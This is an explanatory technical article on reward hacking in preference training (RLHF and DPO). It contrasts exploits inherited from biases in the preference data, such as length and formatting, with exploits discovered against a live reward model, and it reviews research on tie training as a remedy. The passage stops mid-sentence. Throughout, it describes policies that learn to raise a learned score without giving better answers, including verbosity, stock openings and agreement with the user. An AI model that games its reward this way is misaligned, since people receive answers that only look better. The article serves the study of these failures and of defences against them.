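# Reward exploits inherited from preference data and reward exploits discovered against a live reward model

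## Preference data, reward models and the two ways of training on them

Preference training adjusts a language model toward responses that people prefer. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good example answers. Developers collect comparisons because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer. A formula turns the comparisons into a score, and training raises the score. The score only approximates what people want, so a model can learn to score higher without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

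Reward exploits can arise in two ways. The people who compared the answers may have favored something irrelevant, such as length, and the model learns the same preference. Or the score may be wrong for answers unlike any that people compared, and training reinforces those answers when they come up. In both cases the score rises but quality does not, so the two causes are easy to confuse.

For mathematics and code, developers have largely moved to rewards that a program can check, such as unit tests. They still use learned scores where no such check exists. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that learned scores remain valuable for clinical counselling and creative writing, because they can capture qualities that are hard to write as rules.

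### From a preference pair to a score

Suppose a company wants an assistant for customer support. A customer asks how to reset a router, and a language model writes two answers. One gives the fix in 40 words, and the other gives the same fix in 200, with an apology and some background. An annotator picks the longer one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one preference pair, and the company collects many thousands of them.

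The annotator gives a choice, not a number. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one response beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

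Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

A reward model is a network that supplies these scores, often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimizing

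$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser. A pair costs 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner leads by three points, and 3.05 when it trails by three.

This loss depends on which response was chosen but not on why, so if longer answers usually win, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length. The loss also has no term for responses outside the pairs. The reward model still scores those responses by generalizing from the pairs, but the data provide no check on those scores.

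### The objective of online training

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Online training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

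The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in what the policy generates.

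The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out line by line, shows that for each prompt the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$.

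Because of the exponential, small errors in the reward can change the optimal policy a lot. Suppose the support company's reward model gives three points too many to any answer that opens with "Splendid". The reference policy opens one answer in 10,000 that way, and these answers would otherwise score like the rest. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that opening by $e^{6}$, about 400, and uses it in roughly 4% of answers. With $\beta=0.25$, the factor is $e^{12}$, about 163,000, and the share is 94%. These figures are for the exact optimum. A real training run gets only part of the way there, and it can learn only from responses the policy produces.

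### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the policy itself:

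$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. It starts at zero for every response, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Each gradient step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a weight that is close to one for pairs the policy orders badly wrong and close to zero for pairs it already orders well. (Because responses share the network's parameters, the net effect on any one probability can differ from the push.)

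DPO therefore still fits a reward model, a point Lambert says people often misunderstand. The reward model and the policy are the same network, so they share any mistakes.

### Offline, online and in rounds

The preference pairs never determine the reward of every possible response, so it matters which responses are used in training. If the pairs did determine every reward, both training methods would lead to the same policy.

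Offline training uses only the response pairs in the dataset. For the router question, DPO compares the 40-word answer with the 200-word one. It doesn't sample a third answer or get a score for one that could correct the policy. The responses in the dataset need not come from the model being trained. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two models from 2025, took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. In use, however, the policy continues from text it has generated itself, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of offline methods to this mismatch between training and use.

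Online training first uses the same pairs to train a reward model. The policy then generates new responses, and the reward model scores each of them, including responses unlike any that annotators compared. Baldo and colleagues use a common version of this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, and the update raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. The new scores can steer the policy away from bad answers that are missing from the dataset, but they add no new human judgement. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress this point in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, because in most other reinforcement learning the online learner receives the true reward. They compared online and offline training using the same loss function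 and changed only the source of the responses.

The same algorithm can train online or offline. *Humanline* (2025) notes that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic online algorithm, performs much like offline DPO when it runs on static data. DPO can also run online if the policy writes the responses and a reward model picks the best and worst of them as a pair. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the difference as a matter of degree, measured by the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Training is online if that model is refreshed after every update and offline if it is never refreshed. They also tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates.

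Training in rounds refreshes the preference data relatively slowly. In each round, the current policy writes a batch of responses, people or a reward model label them, and the policy trains on the new pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes such methods as only partially online, because the data arrive in batches after each model update. The policy therefore learns from a fixed set of responses within each round, and the updated policy writes the responses for the next one.

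### Three ways to go wrong

Telling whether training has gone wrong requires a better measure than the score that training raises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of the annotators and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The smaller model's score is the proxy reward, and the large model's score is the gold reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Outside such experiments, nobody observes the gold reward directly, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes this limitation in its model. Baldo and colleagues use an external benchmark instead.

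An **inherited exploit** is a behaviour that raises the learned reward because it is already associated with winning in the preference data, even though it does not make responses better. The support assistant's long answers are an example. Length is a spurious feature here because it predicts the preference label without improving the answer. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) formalises this by dividing a response's features into core features, which the preference depends on, and spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. DPO can lower its loss by using either kind.

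Longer answers may win because annotators prefer informative answers, which tend to be longer. They may also win because annotators take length as a sign of care, while the company wants short calls and working routers. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out this second case, where the labels differ from what people actually want. In both cases, the correlation between length and preference is in the pairs before training starts, and anyone can find it by counting how often the longer answer wins. Both offline and online training can learn it.

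A **discovered exploit** raises the learned reward through an error that the reward model makes outside its training data. The policy comes across the error while sampling answers, and training reinforces it because those answers score highly. For example, no answer in the company's pairs opens with "Splendid", so counting words in the pairs would not reveal that exploit. The policy has to write such an answer first. If one answer in 10,000 opens with the word and each update uses 512 responses, the batch size that Baldo and colleagues use, this happens about once in 20 updates. If the 15 other answers in the group score alike, the "Splendid" answer scores about 2.8 points above the group's average and the others about 0.2 below. The update makes the word more likely, so later batches contain more of it. DPO on the fixed pairs cannot pick up this flaw, because it never queries the reward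 model.

Something similar happened in practice when Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on a reward model alone. The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. This rise alone does not show that "Okay" is a discovered exploit, because the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, who may have favoured replies that happened to begin that way.

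**Offline extrapolation** can occur without a separate reward model or a pattern in the labels. The DPO loss compares only the two listed responses and does not determine how probability is spread over the others. The loss improves even if training lowers the probability of both router answers, as long as it lowers the short one's more. Probabilities must sum to one, so the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset, perhaps one that tells the customer to buy a new router. No annotator preferred that answer and no reward model overrated it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) connect this freedom in the loss to their finding that offline methods also get better and then worse as the policy drifts from the reference.

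Real exploits do not always fit into just one of these categories. Suppose the company's preference pairs contain answers of up to 300 words, and longer answers really were better in that range, but online training pushes the policy to write 2,000 words. The reward model learned to prefer longer answers from the data, but its error occurs on answers far longer than any in the data.

### Where the distinction comes from

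Gao and colleagues used answer length to illustrate two mechanisms from Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In extremal Goodhart, the policy's responses move outside the range the reward model was trained on, where its scores stop tracking quality. In causal Goodhart, a feature such as length correlates with quality without causing it. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for the fall in gold reward that they measured.

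Rafailov and colleagues (2024) make the same division in plainer terms. They list two prevailing explanations of overoptimization in online training: errors on responses outside the reward model's data, and spurious correlations inside the learned reward. They add that the spurious correlations were not at the forefront of language-model research. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) called the problem of spurious correlations "reward confusion". A December 2024 blog post by Deng and Yang called it "data-induced reward hacking", again with length as the example, and linked it to earlier research on shortcuts in classifiers.

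Researchers still use the term "reward hacking" loosely. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to offline DPO runs in which the policy keeps widening the gap between winners and losers without a matching improvement. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give both mechanisms a single explanation, in which strong optimization pushes the policy into regions that the evaluator's data barely covered, and superficial correlates of quality dominate the score there. This explanation fits the 2,000-word answer well but "Splendid" poorly, because that word correlates with nothing in the company's data.

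## How a pattern in the labels becomes a habit of the policy

A policy inherits an exploit when training on a regularity in the preference pairs changes what the policy writes. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out how this happens in a model small enough to solve by hand. They conclude that DPO generally learns to rely on spurious features even if people's preferences ignore them, and that more data from the same source does not help. Their algebra is right, but the conclusion needs a further condition, because the reliance disappears by the end of training under the most standard assumption about how annotators choose.

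### A policy with two weights

Each response can be described by two numbers. One is a causal feature $c$ (the paper's name for a core feature), such as how clearly an answer explains the router fix, and the other is a spurious feature $s$, such as length. Moya and colleagues assume that changing $s$ while holding $c$ fixed would not change which answer people prefer. Longer answers can still win more often if they tend to be clearer.

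The policy is log-linear, which means that training can only reweight the reference policy's responses according to these two numbers:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta_c\,c(x,y)+\theta_s\,s(x,y)\big)$$

Both weights start at zero. A positive $\theta_s$ at the end of training means the policy favours long answers more than the reference policy did.

Let $\Delta=(\Delta_c,\Delta_s)$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The implicit rewards of the two responses differ by $\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta$, so the DPO loss becomes $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta)]$, which is the loss for logistic regression. The fitted $\theta$ depends largely on two summaries of the data. The mean difference $\mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$ is the winners' average lead over the losers on each feature. The second-moment matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$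 measures how much the answers in a pair differ on each feature (its diagonal) and how far the differences on the two features go together (its off-diagonal entry, the cross-moment).

### From the first update to the optimum

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta)\big)\,\Delta\big]$$

At the start, $\theta$ is zero, so every pair has weight one half and the update direction is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$. If winners are longer than losers on average, the first update makes the policy favour longer responses.

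Later updates can undo this, because each pair counts for less as the policy comes to order it correctly. To find where the weights settle, Moya and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line, $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, which is off by less than 0.02 while $z$ stays between −1 and 1. The direction becomes $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu-\tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\theta$, and it reaches zero at

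$$\theta^*=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Take $\beta=1$. Suppose that winners lead losers by 0.4 on clarity and 0.2 on length, that the squared difference on each feature averages 1, and that the product of the two differences averages 0.3. Then

$$\theta^*=2\begin{pmatrix}1&0.3\\0.3&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.2\end{pmatrix}=\frac{2}{0.91}\begin{pmatrix}0.4-0.06\\0.2-0.12\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.75\\0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

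One extra unit of length now raises the odds of the longer of two equally clear answers by 19% relative to the reference policy. The implicit reward $\beta\theta^*$ is the same for every $\beta$, but a smaller $\beta$ again magnifies its effect on the policy. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the same data give length a weight of about 1.8, and one extra unit multiplies the odds by almost six.

### Mean bias and leakage

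When the squared differences average 1 and the cross-moment is $\rho$, the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s^*=\frac{2}{\beta}\left(\frac{\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}-\frac{\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}\right)$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term mean bias, because it comes from winners having more of the spurious feature on average, and the second leakage, because it comes from the correlation between the two features. In the example, mean bias is 0.44 and leakage is −0.26.

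When the causal feature and length rise together, the causal feature reduces the weight on length, although the word "leakage" suggests that it adds to it. With a cross-moment of 0.3, a lead of 0.4 in clarity accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 lead in length, so length gets weight only for the remaining 0.08.

Either channel can affect the length weight on its own. With no correlation between the features, the weight rises to 0.40. If the cross-moment stays at 0.3 but winners are not longer than losers on average, the weight is −0.26 and the policy learns to avoid length. Given the correlation, such clear winners should have been longer, so the fit penalizes length.

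By the paper's theorem, the spurious weight at this optimum is "generically" nonzero if the mean spurious difference or the cross-moment is nonzero. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a random choice of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would almost never produce one.

More pairs from the same source do not change this, because the formula for $\theta^*$ contains $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but not the number of pairs. A larger sample only estimates the same optimum more precisely. Moya and colleagues accordingly split the loss in deployment into an estimation term, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, and a shift term, which doesn't. When only the spurious statistics change, the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers changes by about

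$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s\,\big(\mu_s^{\text{deployment}}-\mu_s^{\text{training}}\big)$$

If length stays correlated with winning, relying on it does not lower the log-likelihood. If the winning answer's average lead in length flips from 0.2 to −0.2, the log-likelihood falls by about 0.035. But the log-likelihood measures how well the policy ranks existing answers. When the policy writes its own answers, it also makes them longer, and customers pay for the extra length whether or not the statistics of any test set have changed.

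### When the two channels cancel

The theorem lets $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ take any values, but the way people label pairs ties the two together. Suppose annotators judge by clarity alone and choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that the true weights are $\theta^\dagger=(\theta_c^\dagger,0)$. Put the two answers of a pair in random order and call their feature difference $D$. The first answer then wins with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\theta^{\dagger\top}D)$. For small differences, its chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\theta^{\dagger\top}D$. Averaging over pairs gives

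$$\mu\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta^*=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu\approx\theta^\dagger$$

The fit recovers the annotators' own weights, including the zero on length. In the example, a lead of 0.4 in clarity now comes with a lead of exactly $0.3\times0.4=0.12$ in length, and

$$\theta^*=\frac{2}{0.91}\begin{pmatrix}0.4-0.036\\0.12-0.12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

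Winners are longer than losers and length correlates with clarity, so both channels operate, but their effects cancel. They also cancel without the straight-line approximation, because with unlimited data the full DPO loss is minimized at the probabilities that generated the labels, which do not depend on length.

Exact cancellation always occurs when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, from which DPO is derived, and depend only on the causal features. The paper's proof sets exact cancellation aside as one of the measure-zero exceptions, which would be reasonable if the statistics of preference data were arbitrary. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory does not require annotators to follow Bradley-Terry, but in practice the theorem's conclusion holds only if annotators depart from Bradley-Terry or something else goes wrong.

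The first update still moves the policy toward length because $\mu_s$ is positive, at 0.12. If training takes small steps on the linearized loss, the length weight peaks at about 0.09, when the clarity weight is 0.50. The length weight then falls to zero as the clarity weight approaches 0.8.

An appendix to the paper contains a run close to this test. Moya and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs with five causal features and five spurious ones, correlated the two groups, and had simulated Bradley-Terry annotators use only the causal features. They then trained for 15,000 steps and repeated the run with 30 random seeds. The size of the spurious weights rose above the predicted value, then gradually fell, but ended above it. They attribute the mismatch to margins that had grown past 1, where the straight-line approximation fails. Cancellation would also produce a rise followed by a fall, and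 some spurious weight would remain even then because the sample is finite.

Another of their linear experiments seems to show the opposite. Its labels also follow a logistic curve in the causal features, but when the spurious features change sign at test time, accuracy levels off just below chance, however large the training set. A model that ignored the spurious features would lose no accuracy. The spurious features in this run most likely carried information about the label that the causal features lacked. Moya and colleagues describe the spurious features in their linear tests as correlated with both the causal features and the preferences, and only the correlation with the preferences would produce such a large drop in accuracy.

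### What lasting reliance needs

For the spurious weight to survive, at least one assumption behind the cancellation has to fail.

The annotators may be biased. Bradley-Terry annotators would produce the original example, with its lead of 0.2 in length, if they gave length about a quarter of the weight they gave clarity. DPO then trains the policy to match this bias. Researchers have measured such biases toward length, formatting, hedging and agreement with the user.

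The policy may also lack a good measure of the causal feature. Take the unbiased labels again, and suppose the model cannot detect clarity at all. Length is then its only clue to which answer won, and the optimal length weight is 0.24 instead of zero. If the model does detect clarity, but with noise as large as the differences in clarity, the length weight is 0.13. This seems likely to be common, because a model can detect an answer's length far more easily than it can tell whether the fix will work.

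In several of the published simulations, the spurious features carry evidence about quality that the causal features lack. In *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, simulated annotators choose according to a hidden quality that the causal features measure only with noise. The spurious features also track that quality, so the model relies on them even when an exact solver trains it to its optimum. In a similar neural-network test by Moya and colleagues, one spurious input reveals the hidden quality much more precisely than the ten noisy causal features do. When the test reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, because the network had learned to use the best evidence in its training data.

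Cancellation can fail in a third way if annotators do not follow the logistic curve. Suppose they pick the clearer answer 90% of the time, however large the gap. In half of the pairs, the clearer answer leads by one unit on clarity and one on length. In the other half, it leads by three units on clarity and the lengths are equal. To predict 90% everywhere, the model needs a margin of 2.2 on both kinds of pair, so it must put a weight of 0.73 on clarity and 1.46 on length. The annotators never looked at length, but the model uses it to make up for the small gap in clarity in the first half of the pairs. Departing from the logistic curve is not enough by itself to cause this, however. If the features are jointly Gaussian, length is a multiple of clarity plus independent noise, and any weight on that noise raises the loss.

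Finally, training may stop while the length weight is still rising or falling. How long the weight takes to fall depends on the correlation. In the two-feature model, training separates the two features at a rate proportional to $1-\rho$, so separation is 70 times slower at $\rho = 0.99$ than at $\rho = 0.3$. Until the features separate, they carry nearly equal weight. Early stopping is also the only case in which more data from the same source could help, because a single pass over a larger dataset takes more steps.

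### Ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged. They add pairs of equally good responses, called ties, that differ in their spurious features, and pick the winner of each pair by coin flip.

If both orders of a tie appear equally often and the policy's margin between the two responses is $m$, the average loss is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)]$. This is 0.69 at $m=0$ and 1.13 at $m=2$. A nonzero margin raises the loss on the order it gets wrong by more than it lowers the loss on the order it gets right, so the average loss is lowest at $m=0$. Since the two responses match on the causal feature, training can shrink the margin only by shrinking the spurious weight.

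In the formula, ties add nothing to the mean difference and add only to the spurious entry of the second-moment matrix. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data consists of ordinary pairs, the optimum becomes

$$\theta^*_{\mathrm{mix}}=\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\big(\alpha\,\Sigma+(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{tie}}\big)^{-1}\mu$$

The table applies this to the earlier cases. Half of the data are ties, and their squared spurious difference averages 1. Each pair of numbers gives the causal value first and the spurious value second.

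| Data | Mean difference | Cross-moment | Weights without ties | Weights with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.77, 0.08 |
| Mean bias only | 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Leakage only | 0.4, 0 | 0.3 | 0.88, −0.26 | 0.84, −0.13 |
| Unbiased Bradley-Terry labels | 0.4, 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.80, 0 | 0.80, 0 |

Ties roughly halve the spurious weight, whether it is positive or negative, and do no harm where it was already zero. With a single spurious feature, the formula always gives a reduction. With several, the proof requires an extra stability assumption, because ties that vary in only one feature can shift some of the policy's reliance to another. Suppose, ignoring the causal feature, that length and bullet points each have a mean difference of 0.2 and that their cross-moment is 0.5. Both get a weight of 0.27. If half of the data are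 ties that vary only in length, the length weight drops to 0.11 but the bullet-point weight rises to 0.34.

Someone also has to decide which responses are equally good. If annotators who like long answers decide, they will call a clear short answer and a vaguer long one a tie, and training on such ties preserves the bias. The method therefore helps with biased labels only if the ties are judged more carefully than the original preferences were. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties systematically.

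*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) addresses a related problem in teaching a model new facts. Each training pair contains a reference answer, marked as preferred, and the model's own answer to the same question. About two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct, so in most pairs the two answers differed only in style. Ordinary DPO penalized those correct answers along with the wrong ones and did not improve accuracy. Yamamoto and Kawahara use a judge model to find the style-only pairs and then reverse their labels, rather than labelling them at random. They weight the reversed pairs so that the two groups' effects on style cancel. With two pairs that differ in factual correctness and three that differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3.

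This removes mean bias from the first update, which ties don't do. But the optimum may still be biased. If the style difference is the same in every pair, as their analysis assumes, long training on the reversed pairs would teach the model to prefer its own style to that of the reference answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit training to keep the model close to its starting point, and report an accuracy of 0.982 on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time.

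### The hotel experiments

To test ties on a language model, Moya and colleagues created a synthetic dataset of hotel choices. A hotel's true value depends on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Its street number, building age, lobby size, number of employees and a few other details do not affect the value, but in the training data they track it with a correlation strength of 0.99. Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 pairs in which the preferred hotel always had the higher true value. They then added enough ties to make up 30% of the data.

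| Accuracy on new hotel pairs | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Correlations removed | 74% | 83% |
| Correlations reversed | 64% | 87% |

Without ties, the model clearly relied on the irrelevant details. Adding ties removed much of that reliance without lowering accuracy on familiar data, and the first few ties produced most of the improvement. When ties made up only a tenth of the data, accuracy under reversed correlations rose by 11 points. Some reliance remained, because the model's scores still differed across the three tests, whereas a model that ignored the irrelevant details would score about the same in all of them.

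The experiment does not show why the reliance arose. The labels contain no bias, which rules out the first explanation, but the other three remain possible. The model has to work out each hotel's value from a paragraph of text. The better hotel always wins, whereas under a logistic curve it would sometimes lose. Training consisted of a single pass, about 625 updates, on features that almost always moved together. Given how slowly such features separate in the two-feature model, longer training might have removed part of the reliance even without ties.

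*Selective Tie Learning* first trains a model without ties, then selects the ties whose two responses differ most in that model's implicit reward, because ties on which the model is already indifferent teach it nothing. The method doesn't need a list of spurious features. On a revised hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for 500 random ties. A second task used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with blue-diamond emojis inserted mostly into the safe ones. When that correlation was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

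Accuracy under reversed correlations can mislead, because a model that has learned to penalize emojis would also do well there. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore adds a test in which the spurious features carry no information. In its log-linear simulation, accuracy on that test rose from 71.0% without ties to 80.2% with 100 chosen ties, so the gain did not come from a reversed bias. Accuracy on the training distribution fell slightly as the number of ties grew, from 86.0% to 84.2% with all 500, because the spurious features are useful for prediction there and the model relied on them less.

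In all of these tests, the experimenters introduced the spurious correlation themselves. Even in the emoji task, which starts from real answers, they added the emojis. This lets them measure reliance exactly, but the tests don't show how much ties would reduce a bias such as favoring longer answers in ordinary preference data, where quality and length are hard to separate.

### The same fit in a reward model

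A separate reward model that is linear in the same features learns the same weights, because its loss is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and no reference policy. In the original example, it scores a response as $0.75c+0.18s$, so online training reinforces longer answers from the start.

Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a small set of items in which one causal feature and one spurious feature always differ together. The true weight is 0.1 for the causal feature and 0 for the spurious one. The comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, and a fit that starts from zero splits it evenly. More comparisons of the same kind could not separate the weights, but adding ties between items that differ only in the spurious feature would.

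*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* traced such an error into online training in simple grid worlds. In one task, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, although stopping anywhere would also calm it. The experimenters fitted a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, then trained the agent online with PPO. On a version of the task with lava in the way, ordinary reward learning gave an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Returns varied this much because in some runs the reward model had learned the spurious goal of calm water before the agent began training.

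## Length, formatting, hedging and agreement in annotated data

In ordinary preference data, preferred answers tend to be longer and more formatted than rejected ones, and they hedge slightly less often. A preference for agreement with the user is harder to detect in the labels, but offline training can still increase agreement. Each of these features sometimes makes an answer better, since some questions need long answers and some users are right. Counting how often the preferred answer has more of a feature therefore measures a correlation but does not show whether it is spurious.

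### Counts from large datasets

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted words and formatting in four collections of preference pairs. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users who compared two models' answers. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to judge many models' answers against GPT-4's own. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. RLHFlow combines many open datasets. In each cell below, the first number is for preferred answers and the second is for rejected ones. Percentages are the shares of answers that contain the format.

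| Dataset | Labeller | Average words | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192, 160 | 7.6%, 4.5% | 38.8%, 31.7% | 0.7%, 0.6% | 1.2%, 1.1% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325, 239 | 42.8%, 16.8% | 61.7%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 1.4% | 1.6%, 1.3% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198, 175 | 3.2%, 2.6% | 34.5%, 27.9% | 1.1%, 1.0% | 3.2%, 2.3% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167, 140 | 2.4%, 1.7% | 15.0%, 10.8% | 0.5%, 0.6% | 2.2%, 1.9% |

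Preferred answers are 13% to 36% longer, and they contain more lists and bold text in every dataset. AlpacaEval has the widest gaps, but they reflect both the judge's preferences and differences between the 258 models that wrote the answers. If better models also use more bold text, bold text will correlate with winning whether or not the judge favors it.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured which answer in each pair had more of a trait, rather than whether the trait was present. A language model judged, for example, which answer was more verbose, and the study compared its choices with the annotators' votes. The measure equals the share of all pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost. In Chatbot Arena data, this was 17 percentage points for structured formatting, 16 for verbosity and only 11 for factual correctness,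 though the correctness figure partly reflects how many pairs differ in correctness at all.

The size of the lead varies with the labeller. In the MultiPref dataset, verbosity led by 30 and 32 points with two groups of human experts, by 37 with both groups of non-experts, and by 38 with GPT-4-Turbo. Some of the non-experts' preference is probably for length itself, because experts would have little reason to favour long answers less if those answers won only because they contained more useful information.

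### How a small lead can double the length of answers

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports much smaller length gaps in two human-labelled datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. If the lengths of the two summaries in a pair vary independently, this gap means that annotators preferred the longer one about 56% of the time.

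Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on each dataset with DPO. They tried three values of $\beta$ and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. On average, the answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and their lengths lay well outside the data's usual range. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

A rough calculation shows how a lead of under three tokens can have such a large effect. Suppose that only length gets any weight, and that both answers in a pair come from the reference policy. Let the lengths of its answers to a given prompt follow a normal distribution with variance $v$. The difference in length within a pair then has variance $2v$. If winners lead by $\mu$ tokens on average, the formula for the DPO optimum in the two-weight model makes the implicit reward rise by about $\mu/v$ per token. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's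 probability by the exponential of this reward over $\beta$, which raises the average length by

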